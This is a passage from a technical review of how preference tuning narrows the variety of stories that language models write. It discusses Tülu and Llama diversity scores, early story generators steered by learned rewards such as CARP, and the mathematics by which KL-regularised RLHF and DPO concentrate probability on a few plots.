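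The experiment used 100 prompts from WritingPrompts and compared versions of Meta's Llama models at different stages of training. Most of the tuned versions belong to the Tülu series, which other researchers built on Meta's base models. These are the average scores out of 100 for models based on Llama 3.1 8B, with no examples in the prompt:

| Model | Quality | Difference between stories | Difference weighted by quality |
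|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3 after PPO | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Meta's own Instruct model | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The middle column of scores, which isn't adjusted for quality, agrees with the narrative-similarity study. The stories become much more alike, and most of the change comes with preference tuning. In the last column, which is adjusted for quality, the tuned Tülu models score about twice as high as the base model because so many of the base model's stories are bad.

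However, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone accounts for that whole gain. Shypula and colleagues report that preference-tuned models did significantly better than fine-tuned ones across their story experiments, but the detailed scores are mixed. For the 70-billion-parameter models with the same kind of prompt, the weighted score falls from 22.8 after SFT to 17.9 after preference tuning with DPO and 16.0 with PPO. When the prompt includes two worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the SFT model comes last instead of first, scoring 17.2, compared with 20.1 for DPO and 19.6 for PPO. Meta's own tuned models mostly score below their base models even with the weighting. The paper gives good evidence that some post-training helps with stories, but much weaker evidence that preference tuning adds anything to SFT.

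Shypula and colleagues also applied a hard quality cutoff to stories, using a smaller set of ten prompts. The post-trained models again clearly beat the base models, but preference tuning's advantage over SFT was borderline.

Both studies can be right. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 stories for the dog prompt. The base model writes three good stories, each with a different plot. The tuned model writes 29 good stories but uses only six plots. It produces twice as many distinct good stories, but most of its good stories repeat one another. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in the programs. The preference-tuned models had more duplicates among their valid programs than the fine-tuned models did, but they wrote enough additional valid programs to make up for it.

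A ranking based on 32 samples can't settle which model would produce the wider range of good stories in a larger sample. If the base model kept producing new plots at the same rate, 320 stories would include about 30 good ones, all different, while the tuned model might still be repeating the same six plots. Few users would read or filter 320 stories to find those 30, but a company building a dataset might.

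Shypula and colleagues had no human stories to compare with, so a weighted score of 19 doesn't show whether a model's stories are nearly as varied as those of human writers. Their results also depend on how GPT-4.1 mini rates story quality. Their criteria for creative writing include originality and the avoidance of clichés, but also a plot with a hook, a crisis and a resolution, so a story that deliberately leaves its conflict open might lose points. If preference tuning pushes models towards neatly resolved plots, a judge using these criteria would reward what makes the stories alike.

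### How much of the similarity comes from the prompt

Stories written for the same prompt are alike partly because of the prompt. If it asks for a dog on the moon, every story will have a dog in it, and a detailed prompt may also fix the narrator, the conflict and the ending. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, examined how much this affects comparisons between models. Payam audited 51,240 stories from StoryScope, an existing collection in which five models from different companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a story for the same 10,248 prompts. StoryScope describes each story by a long list of features, and Payam used 213 of them, such as who narrates and how fully the ending resolves the plot.

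For each pair of models, Payam measured the distance $D_{\text{same}}$ between their stories for one prompt. The comparison figure, $D_{\text{matched}}$, is the distance between one model's story for that prompt and the other model's stories for the three most similar prompts in the collection. The index is the relative gap between the two:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

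The index was 0.409, so stories by different models were 41 per cent closer when they answered the same prompt than when they answered similar ones. The index was positive for all ten pairs of models.

The three most similar prompts were often not very similar, and the index fell as Payam made the match stricter. It was 0.397 when the comparison used only the closest prompt, 0.250 for the 690 prompts that had a close counterpart, and 0.174 for the 383 with the closest counterparts. Some of this fall is inevitable, because if the comparison prompt were a copy of the original, the index would be about zero however alike the models were. The prompts with close counterparts may also differ from the rest in other ways. The index therefore measures how much it matters that two models received the same prompt, but as Payam acknowledges, it can't separate what the prompt dictated from what the models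 would have chosen anyway.

Payam also left out the features most closely related to each prompt, and the result barely changed, from 0.409 to 0.406. But this removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt, so the prompt could still have shaped many of the others.

Human stories written for the same prompts would help to separate the two influences, but StoryScope can't supply them because its prompts were derived from human stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel compared human and model stories written for the same 44 prompts, so the prompt alone can't explain why the models' stories were so much more alike. Forum writers may depart from a prompt more freely than models do, but that would be one of the ways people produce more variety.

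The audit's most worrying result is that coding the features again roughly halved the index. For 40 of the prompts and their closest counterparts, Payam recoded 14 features in 400 stories by correcting AI-suggested labels against the text. The index for these prompts fell from 0.380 with StoryScope's original values to 0.187 with the new ones, although the stories, features and formula were the same. The average distance between two models' stories for the same prompt more than doubled, from 0.138 to 0.320.

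In the stories checked, the two codings agreed 85.5 per cent of the time on the grammatical person of the narration, but only 28.5 per cent of the time on whether the protagonist takes the initiative or merely reacts. Payam doesn't claim that the new labels are better, and they may be biased because one person reviewed them all. Under both codings, the stories in this sample were still more alike when they shared a prompt, but the size of the effect depended as much on who described the plots as on the plots.

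## Early story generators steered by human feedback

In the late 2010s, people often complained that stories from language models lacked direction. The models chose each word or event to follow plausibly from the last few, so a plot might never reach any particular outcome. Researchers wanted to give a story some property chosen in advance, such as a wedding at the end or a cheerful tone. They tried several kinds of reward for this. By 2019, one group was already learning the reward from people's choices, as chatbot developers did later.

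### Plots with a required ending

Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018), in *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, trained a model to end its plots with a chosen kind of event, such as falling in love or getting married. The model had learned from summaries of films with soap-opera plots, which software had reduced to events made up of a subject, a verb, an object and sometimes one more noun. A reward for the ending alone would have come too rarely for the model to learn much, so the researchers used the existing plots to work out a reward for every verb. The reward was higher for verbs that often came before the goal in those plots, and for verbs that came shortly before it. If the goal was falling in love, for example, "meet" would have a higher reward than "leave".

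To keep the model from jumping straight to the goal, they also sorted the verbs into groups by reward and made each event take its verb from the next group up. With both devices, 93.8 per cent of plots reached the goal, compared with 37.7 per cent before this training. Without the grouping, the rate was about 20 per cent. Readers found that events in the new plots came in a more plausible order and were more likely to follow a single plot, but they didn't enjoy the new plots significantly more. The reward was based entirely on old plots, not on human judgments of the new ones.

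### Continuations that people chose

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, learned a reward from human judgments. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on books. For each book excerpt, a labeler read four continuations, each about a sentence long, and picked the most "positive and happy" one in one task or the most "vividly descriptive" one in the other. They trained the reward model on these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four options, in which the probability that option $b$ wins is $e^{r_b}/\sum_i e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the reward for option $i$.

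Each style had its own reward model and its own tuned language model. With 5,000 human choices per style, labelers preferred the tuned model's continuation to the original model's for 88 per cent of excerpts in the happy task and 86 per cent in the descriptive one. The tuning worked even though the labels were noisy. In the happy task, two labelers picked the same continuation out of four only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

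The labelers judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. To show what happens without the penalty, they trained a model without it, using scores from a classifier of product reviews in place of the labelers' judgments. All six samples printed in the paper, two for each of three excerpts, are the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this model's output an average score equivalent to 99.97 per cent positive. Adding a bonus for randomness made the strings differ slightly, but they were still gibberish.

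With the penalty, the happy continuations are readable but rely heavily on smiles. For two of the three excerpts printed in the paper, every continuation from the tuned model contains a smile, and none from the original model does. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and in all three of the tuned model's continuations the officer smiles at them. The instructions called for happiness, which characters can show in many other ways. The printed samples are too few to establish how common the smiles were.

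*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post, describes a more extreme case reported by Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors. OpenAI had accidentally trained a model too far against a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up at a wedding party regardless of the opening. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the model abandoned the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The anecdote is second-hand and includes no data.

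### Adjusting the next word instead

Training a copy of a large model for every style is expensive. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, left the large model alone and used a small one to adjust its next-token probabilities. The small model trains on labeled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and learns to predict the next token under each label. Bayes' rule then turns its two predictions into the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class $c$ if the next token is $x_t$. The software multiplies this into the large model's own probability:

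$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_t, x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

The exponent $\omega$ sets how strongly the small model affects the choice of the next word. Suppose "barked" and "whimpered" are otherwise equally likely to come next in the dog story, and the small model gives the text an 80 per cent chance of being cheerful after "barked" and a 40 per cent chance after "whimpered". If $\omega$ is 2, "barked" becomes four times as likely as "whimpered".

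Comparing two labels also cancels any bias they share. A model trained on film reviews will predict "cinematic" too often under both labels, so the word counts as evidence for neither. Krause and colleagues could therefore use film reviews to control the tone of book text. In a test with the openings of 50 book chapters, raters found that the guided text had the intended tone and still read like a book. Text that the small model generated by itself did not read like a book. A version trained on just four topics could also steer text towards new topics, given only a keyword.

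In these experiments, the software always chose the most likely token after the adjustment, and the variety came from changing the prompt. Sending the dog prompt twice with the same requested tone would therefore produce the same story.

### Learning from writers' critiques

GeDi needs a collection of labeled texts for each new kind of property, and few such collections exist for fiction. In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) looked for a more general source of feedback in readers' comments on unpublished stories. They assembled 1,378,696 passage-critique pairs from more than 80,000 stories. Before training, they masked any phrase of four or more words that a critique quoted from its passage, and replaced names with generic ones. Otherwise a model could have matched the pairs by looking for shared words.

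CARP, short for Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing, has two parts. One turns a passage into an embedding and the other does the same for a critique. Training takes a batch of $n$ pairs and makes each passage embedding $p_i$ closer to its own critique $c_i$ than to the other critiques in the batch, by reducing

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\tau \cos(p_i, c_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(\tau \cos(p_i, c_j)\big)}$$

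where $\tau$ is a scale that the model also learns. A matching term does the same for each critique. The batches had 2,048 pairs, so the task was like picking the right comment from a pile of 2,048. On held-out pairs, the largest version reached an accuracy of 17.6 per cent. A much higher figure was probably out of reach, because a comment such as "I think you can cut this" would suit thousands of passages.

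Once CARP is trained, a user can write any comment and see how well it fits a story. Matiana and colleagues tested this with 200 people and seven very short stories. The participants chose suitable comments from a list of nine, including "This kind of drags on" and "Could use more visual imagery." CARP's scores were closer to their choices than those of GPT-J, a much larger language model, whether the team prompted GPT-J or fine-tuned it on the critiques. However, seven stories is a small sample, and they came from the researchers' colleagues.

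A high score from CARP means that a comment suits a passage, not necessarily that readers like the passage. By an automatic count, only 32 per cent of the critiques were positive, because commenters mostly pointed out problems. CARP therefore learned a lot about what readers notice, but less directly what they enjoy. The people who host the critiques have kept them private, so outsiders can't easily check them for bias.

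### Critiques as a reward

In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) used CARP's score as a reward. They first fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 750 million parameters on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. They then picked a criterion, such as vivid imagery, and trained the model with PPO and a KL penalty. At each step, the model received the first five tokens of a story and wrote a continuation of at most 60 tokens, and CARP scored how well the continuation fitted the criterion. The team adjusted only the last two layers, and a run took about an hour on one GPU.

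The results were unreliable. For some criteria the generator exploited the reward and collapsed, and for others it learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues attribute both problems to CARP's many middling scores, which make it hard for PPO to distinguish good continuations from poor ones. The scores also mixed up different properties. In early experiments, the model often confused extreme violence with humor.

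The samples in the paper's appendix show another kind of confusion. Five of the ten stories meant to have a good main character mention homelessness. Some describe a kind act, such as buying food for a man in a park, but in one a homeless man dies and nobody does anything good. Several of the "evil" stories simply contain the word "evil", including one that begins "This story was about an evil clown."

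To repair the reward, the team turned CARP's open-ended comparison into something like a multiple-choice question. They first ran a clustering algorithm on the embeddings of the critiques, which found 91 groups and left about half of the critiques ungrouped. The researchers read samples from each group and found that many had a clear theme, such as plot twists, confusing dialogue or horses. They merged groups with the same theme and dropped the unclear ones. For the new reward, they chose six well-separated themes: accidents, family, fighting, imagery, music and religion.

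They then retrained CARP to decide which of the six themes a passage fits, using 1,000 examples of each. The user now picks a theme instead of writing a criterion, so the model needs something else to compare the passage with. For each theme, it learns an artificial critique, a row of numbers that replaces the words of a comment but doesn't correspond to actual words. This technique, called context optimization (CoOp), comes from models that match pictures with captions, and the new reward model is named CARP CoOp after it.

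The reward depends on the probability the reward model assigns to the chosen theme compared with the other five. A continuation that partly fits every theme might have earned a decent score from plain CARP, but it now earns little. This signal is stronger, but users have to choose from a list, whereas plain CARP accepted any criterion they could put into words.

The critiques rarely discuss whether a character is good or evil, so the team needed other data for that property. They took situations from *Moral Stories*, a collection of 12,000 short narratives about moral and immoral actions, and had GPT-J write story segments and label the character in each as good, neutral or evil. The second reward is based on the resulting 17,157 examples, so its labels came from a language model rather than from readers.

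### What readers recognised

Castricato and colleagues compared four methods on nine properties, the six themes and the three kinds of character, which made 36 generators. Besides the models trained with plain CARP and CARP CoOp, they tested GPT-2 guided by GeDi and a prompted model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which is more than 20 times as large as the GPT-2 model. They recruited 25 people, each of whom read 44 segments and chose the property that best described each one. These are the percentages of segments for which readers picked the intended property:

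| Method | Theme | Character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 guided by GeDi | 37.1 | 56.1 |
| Prompted GPT-NeoX-20B | 48.9 | 46.0 |
| GPT-2 trained with plain CARP | 53.3 | 50.6 |
| GPT-2 trained with CARP CoOp | 61.5 | 67.5 |

Random guessing would score about 17 per cent on the six themes and 33 per cent on the three kinds of character. The study collected 1,100 readings, or roughly 180 for each theme score if they were spread evenly. With so few readings, plain CARP's four-point lead over the prompted model could be chance, but CARP CoOp's 13-point lead is harder to attribute to chance. CARP CoOp beat the prompted model on every theme except religion.

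The comparison favored CARP CoOp in some respects. Castricato and colleagues tested themes with an existing GeDi model that had not been trained on all of them. When they trained GeDi on the good, neutral and evil examples, it beat the much larger prompted model, GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-NeoX-20B was also a base model, and one of its "neutral" stories breaks off into a multiple-choice question about the passage. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a current chatbot would respond to a request for a fight scene. The researchers also call their results an upper bound of sorts, because they picked themes that were easy to tell apart.

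The study measured whether readers could recognise a property, not whether the stories were good. The paper's showcase example of imagery describes a monster "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness". A reader could easily identify this as imagery, even though "criseness" isn't a word. The segments were also too short to have much of a plot.

The researchers also didn't measure variety, and their test may favour stories that are alike, because the quickest way to make a fight recognisable in 60 tokens is to have somebody throw a punch. The appendix prints eight fighting stories from the model trained with CARP CoOp, and all of them contain the word "punched" or "swung". Somebody throws a punch in five of them and swings an axe or a bat in the other three. The eight stories from the prompted model are much more varied, and include a boxing match, air combat over Iraq, a lioness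 on a lawn and a war against orcs. However, they fit the theme less reliably, and in one of them two old marines talk over a beer.

The good characters show the opposite pattern. Plain CARP produced the run of homeless men, while CARP CoOp's stories are about a trip to the countryside, a puppet show and free food for children, among other subjects. These samples are small and nobody has scored them for variety, so they can't show whether the new reward narrowed the stories overall. They do suggest that the effect depends on which details the reward model scores highest as signs of a property.

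### A chosen criterion or a pooled preference

This kind of steering is meant to reduce variety to some extent, since a person who picks "fighting" wants stories about fights rather than other subjects. Castricato and colleagues trained a separate model for each property, so someone who wanted a story about family could use a different model, and someone with no preference could use the original GPT-2. Together, the models could still cover a wide range of stories, even if each covered only a small part.

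Preference tuning for a general chatbot works differently. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, combined raters' judgments of overall quality on all kinds of requests, and every user got a model tuned to that one reward. Any taste in fiction that the raters shared would affect stories even for users who hadn't asked for it. Users couldn't avoid it by declining to pick a criterion, because it would already be part of the default model.

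The two cases differ in the question raters answer, not in the number of raters. Ziegler and colleagues also pooled the choices of many labelers, but they asked which continuation was happiest, and the resulting model was for people who wanted happy text. If they had asked which continuation was best, the reward would have combined the labelers' tastes in tone, subject and style, and users could not have chosen among them. *StoryAlign* (2026), a later project on reward models for fiction, is closer to this broader question because it builds a benchmark from preferences among stories written for the same premise.

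Steering can still reduce variety in ways the user didn't request. Smiles weren't part of the request for happy text, and homeless men weren't part of the request for a good character. Measuring this loss requires comparing steered stories with others that meet the same criterion, such as generated fight scenes with fight scenes by human writers. A comparison with stories on all subjects would mostly measure the narrowing that the user wanted. None of these early studies compared steered stories with others that met the same criterion.

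Castricato and colleagues' paper is therefore weak evidence about diversity in either direction, and later researchers have not treated it as such. Kirk and colleagues cite it only as an example of story generation, and cite other work as evidence that RLHF reduces diversity.

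## Why training on preferences narrows the range of stories

Preference tuning would make a model's stories more alike even if the raters had excellent taste and the training worked perfectly. This is because RLHF aims to maximize average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the exact solution to this objective, small differences in reward between stories become large differences in their probability.

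### The model that training aims for

For one prompt $x$, the best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each story by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best solution, solve the formula for $r(x,y)$ and put the result into the objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The objective becomes

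$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model has three plots for the dog prompt, and every story with the same plot earns the same reward:

| Plot | Share before tuning | Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
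|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog befriends a robot | 50% | 1.0 | 58% | 92% |
| The dog obeys a robot | 30% | 0.8 | 28% | 7.5% |
| The dog buries a robot | 20% | 0.5 | 14% | 0.2% |

Raters don't see much difference between these stories. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose the friendship story over the burial story only 62 per cent of the time. Before tuning, the model writes the friendship story 2.5 times as often as the burial story, and after tuning with a β of 0.1, that ratio rises to about 370. The average reward rises from 0.84 to 0.98, while the Vendi score by plot falls from 2.8 to 1.3.

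*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for β, so 0.1 is not unusually low. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05 in most of their experiments, and at that value the burial plot would turn up about once in 56,000 stories. But a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

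The reward term contains nothing about variety, since it averages scores that the reward model gives to one story at a time. The KL penalty does contain something of the kind. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right] = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the model spreads its probability over more texts, and the other part favours texts to which the reference model assigns high probability. So the objective does favour spreading out, but with a weight of only β. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a new plot from a new wording of the same plot. A model that writes a thousand wordings of the friendship story equally often has the same entropy as one that writes a thousand stories with different plots equally often.

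The same paper uses this result to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the reference model could produce keeps some probability. This is true of the formula, but the remaining probability can be too small to help a user. At 0.2 per cent, a user would need about 400 requests on average to see the burial story once.

### Stories that raters like equally

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine how the best solution treats any two outputs. In the ratio of their probabilities, $Z(x)$ cancels:

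$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two outputs start out equally likely, only the last term matters. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the output with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If raters like the burial story as much as the friendship story, but the reference model writes the friendship story 100 times as often, the ideal tuned model will also write it 100 times as often. Weakening the penalty lets the model move further from the reference model, but it doesn't help a rare story that is only as good as a common one. At a β of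 0.1, the burial story would need a reward 0.46 points higher than the friendship story's to become equally likely, which means raters would have to prefer it in 61 per cent of comparisons between the two.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both, using several values of β and different random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. This output is less varied than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio. Chance may explain the difference, if a run happened to produce and reward one number more often early in training, making that number even more likely later.

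The researchers also trained a small chat model on WildChat prompts, with a reward model as the judge, and tested it on creative questions. Training with either of two standard algorithms lowered the diversity of meaning from 0.220 to about 0.19, while the variety of words and phrases rose. The number of clearly different answers fell slightly, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other. So a real training run can narrow a model much less than the ideal solution would.

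Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the best solution is more varied. It gives every output above a quality threshold a bonus that exactly offsets how rare the output was under the reference model. If the threshold for the dog stories were 0.8, the friendship and obedience plots would each get about 50 per cent, and burial about 0.1 per cent. In the number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On the creative questions, the better of two versions raised the number of clearly different answers to 4.62, but diversity of meaning stayed at 0.193. MARA aims to make every good text equally likely, so a plot with many good wordings would still appear more often than a plot with few.

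### A preference for the familiar

The examples so far take the rewards as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters' choices are themselves biased towards typical text. They cite research in psychology showing that people tend to like things they have met before and find easy to process. To model this typicality bias, they add a bonus for familiarity to the reward, leaving aside noise:

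$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + m(x,y)$$

Here $m$ is the output's real merit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The log-probability under a base model stands in for familiarity, because a base model has learned which text is common. Putting this reward into the best solution gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{m(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

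A familiar plot therefore has two advantages, because the tuned model starts from a reference model that already produces it more often, and raters reward familiarity. Suppose the three dog plots have equal merit. Without the bias, their shares would stay at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the shares become about 95, 4 and 0.4 per cent. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, which matters a lot in fiction because many stories are about equally good.

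To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

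The result may not measure a bias. Two replies can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and if a base model gives the clearer one a higher probability, as it may, raters who prefer it would be rewarding real merit. HelpSteer also consists of general replies rather than fiction, and readers may value surprise more in fiction.

A bigger problem with applying these estimates to long stories is that Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, whereas their formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a story of 500 tokens, the total is 500 times the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent is $1+\alpha/(500\beta)$, or about 1.01 with an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The probabilities of the three plots would then barely change from 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The effect could still matter for very unusual stories. A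 story whose total log-probability is 100 lower than that of a conventional one would become about three times rarer relative to it. But the exponent of 6 suits an answer of about one token much better than a story.

### Readers with different tastes

A single reward also has to stand for many readers. Slocum and colleagues consider a population in which a share $p$ of raters prefers one output to another. If the reward model learns this split correctly, the best solution is

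$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer output $y$. Suppose 80 per cent of readers prefer a warm ending to the dog story and 20 per cent prefer a bleak one, and the reference model writes both equally often. At a β of 0.1, the formula raises the ratio of 4 to 1 to the tenth power, and the tuned model writes the warm ending 99.9999 per cent of the time. Even a split of 55 to 45 becomes 88 to 12. A reader in the minority could still ask for a bleak ending, but would almost never get one by default.

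The reward model doesn't capture why raters disagreed. Four in five readers might always want warmth and the rest always want bleakness, or every reader might choose warmth four times out of five depending on their mood. Both populations produce the same comparisons on average, and so the same reward. The best default may differ between the two populations, but the information needed to choose it is lost before the language model starts training.

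Some disagreement between raters is error. If most raters recognise the better answer but some click the wrong button, a model that exaggerates the majority's choice will do better than one that reproduces the mistakes as often as the raters made them. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that other researchers attribute much of this to random noise. In fiction, more of the disagreement is presumably a matter of taste.

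Slocum and colleagues also make the stronger claim that even if raters don't care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the best solution would choose one of them nearly all the time. Their formula doesn't quite support this. If the raters split exactly evenly, the ratio between the two words stays the same as in the reference model. If they split 51 to 49, the ratio changes by a factor of only 1.5 at a β of 0.1, but by a factor of about 55 at a β of 0.01.

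Setting β to 1 would remove the exaggeration, since $p$ would have an exponent of 1. But the result would still depend on what the reference model already writes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. For example, if the reference model writes the warm ending 99 per cent of the time and the bleak one 1 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of readers prefer the bleak one, a model tuned with a β of 1 still writes the warm ending 98.5 per cent of the time. The paper shows that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove this dependence on the reference model.

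These calculations treat each prompt separately, but stories on different subjects also come to resemble each other, probably because the same reward model scores them all. If it adds 0.3 points for a reconciliation at the end, then at a β of 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of that ending by 20 in both the dog story and the lighthouse story.

Slocum and colleagues tested part of this theory with an objective that gives the entropy part of the penalty its own weight. They could raise this weight without strengthening the pull towards the reference model. They tuned the same chat model on the same preferences with ordinary DPO and with the new objective, then asked each version for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Across 100 stories, the DPO model often gave the doctor the same name, gender and relationship to the patient. In both samples printed in the paper,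 a Dr. Amelia cares for her father.

Doubling the weight of entropy relative to the pull towards the reference model made these details more varied. In theory, this has the same effect as sampling whole stories at a temperature of 2, which would change the shares in the first example from 92, 7.5 and 0.2 per cent to about 75, 21 and 4. Raising the DPO model's ordinary temperature to 1.4 also produced more variety, but one of the printed samples breaks down into fragments of code. The model had been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so some of its habits probably came from that. But both versions learned from the same preferences, so the objective must account for at least part of the difference in variety.

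### What DPO does to the probabilities

In theory, DPO has the same optimal solution as RLHF, and reaching it can require large changes in probability. For example, if 73 per cent of raters prefer one story to another, the reward gap between them is one point. To match that preference rate at a β of 0.1, DPO has to multiply the ratio of the preferred story's probability to the other's by about 22,000.

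Most preference datasets record only a winner and a loser for each pair, not a percentage. For a single pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two grows and never reaches a minimum. If training on that pair alone continued forever, the loser's probability relative to the winner's would shrink towards zero at any value of β. In practice, developers stop training long before that, and the model also has to fit thousands of other pairs.

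The loss also doesn't directly control what happens to stories outside the dataset. The data may contain two stories for the dog prompt, while the model could write billions. When DPO makes both stories in a pair less likely, the lost probability can go to outputs nobody meant to favour, according to research that Karouzos and colleagues cite. Whether those outputs are varied depends on how the network generalises, which the formula for the best solution doesn't describe.

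Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that DPO reduces variety more in a model whose output is still varied. If a model already writes nearly the same story every time, the chosen and rejected texts are both close to what it would write anyway, and the updates are small. If its stories still vary widely, DPO strongly reduces the probability of its less common outputs. This is their interpretation of how diversity changed across several versions of Olmo 3, and they did not test the mechanism separately.

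### When training misses its target

Researchers disagree about whether the target or the training process causes the collapse. The usual explanation is that training minimises the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$, which penalises a model heavily for writing text that is unlikely under the target but only mildly for leaving out text that is likely under it. A model that can't match the whole target will therefore tend to cover only one part of it. Karouzos and colleagues explain DPO's narrowing partly this way.

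GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this explanation applies mainly to simple models, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. A large language model is flexible enough to fit many peaks, so if it fits only one, the target probably had only one. They also found that the opposite direction of the divergence, which many researchers expect to preserve variety, can produce an equally narrow target.

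*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to the limits of the model. If no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the target, training can reach only imperfect options, and a small β favors the one with the highest reward. For example, suppose the reference model writes 50 stories equally often, and training can reach only two models. One writes 25 of those stories equally often and has an average reward of 0.95. The other always writes the same one and has an average reward of 0.99. At a β of 0.05, the varied model has the better overall score, 0.92 compared with 0.79. At a β of 0.01, the repetitive model has the better score, 0.951 compared with 0.943. Its average reward is only 0.04 higher, but the added penalty for dropping the other 24 stories is now even smaller.

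The length of training also matters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising average reward itself causes collapse, and that weak regularisation or too little exploration does not fully explain it. Under idealised conditions, the gap between two outcomes' log-probabilities keeps growing at a rate proportional to the difference in their rewards. More training therefore has much the same effect as a smaller β, which may be why short runs lose less variety than the objective's optimal solution would.

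All of these accounts predict that a larger β preserves more variety but lowers reward. Kirk and colleagues tested this by training a model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. As expected, a larger β generally led to worse summaries, but it also reduced within-prompt diversity, contrary to the prediction.

The reversal is hard to explain if the runs reached their best solutions. As β grows, the best solution moves back towards the reference model, which here is the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT model's summaries were much more varied than those of the standard RLHF model, so a run with a β of 1 should have been closer to the SFT model in variety. It was less varied instead, which suggests that training failed to find the best solution.

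One possible reason is that the other settings didn't suit the heavier penalty. Kirk and colleagues list the learning rate and other settings for a β of 0.05. A penalty 20 times as heavy could easily dominate the reward and make the updates noisier, which would also help explain the poorer summaries.

Another possibility is that training responded unevenly to the two parts of the penalty. Raising β strengthens both the credit for entropy and the pull towards text that is likely under the reference model. If the model learned to favour likely text but didn't vary its output enough, it would produce only a few very predictable summaries. This could happen only with imperfect training, because the two parts balance exactly in the best solution.

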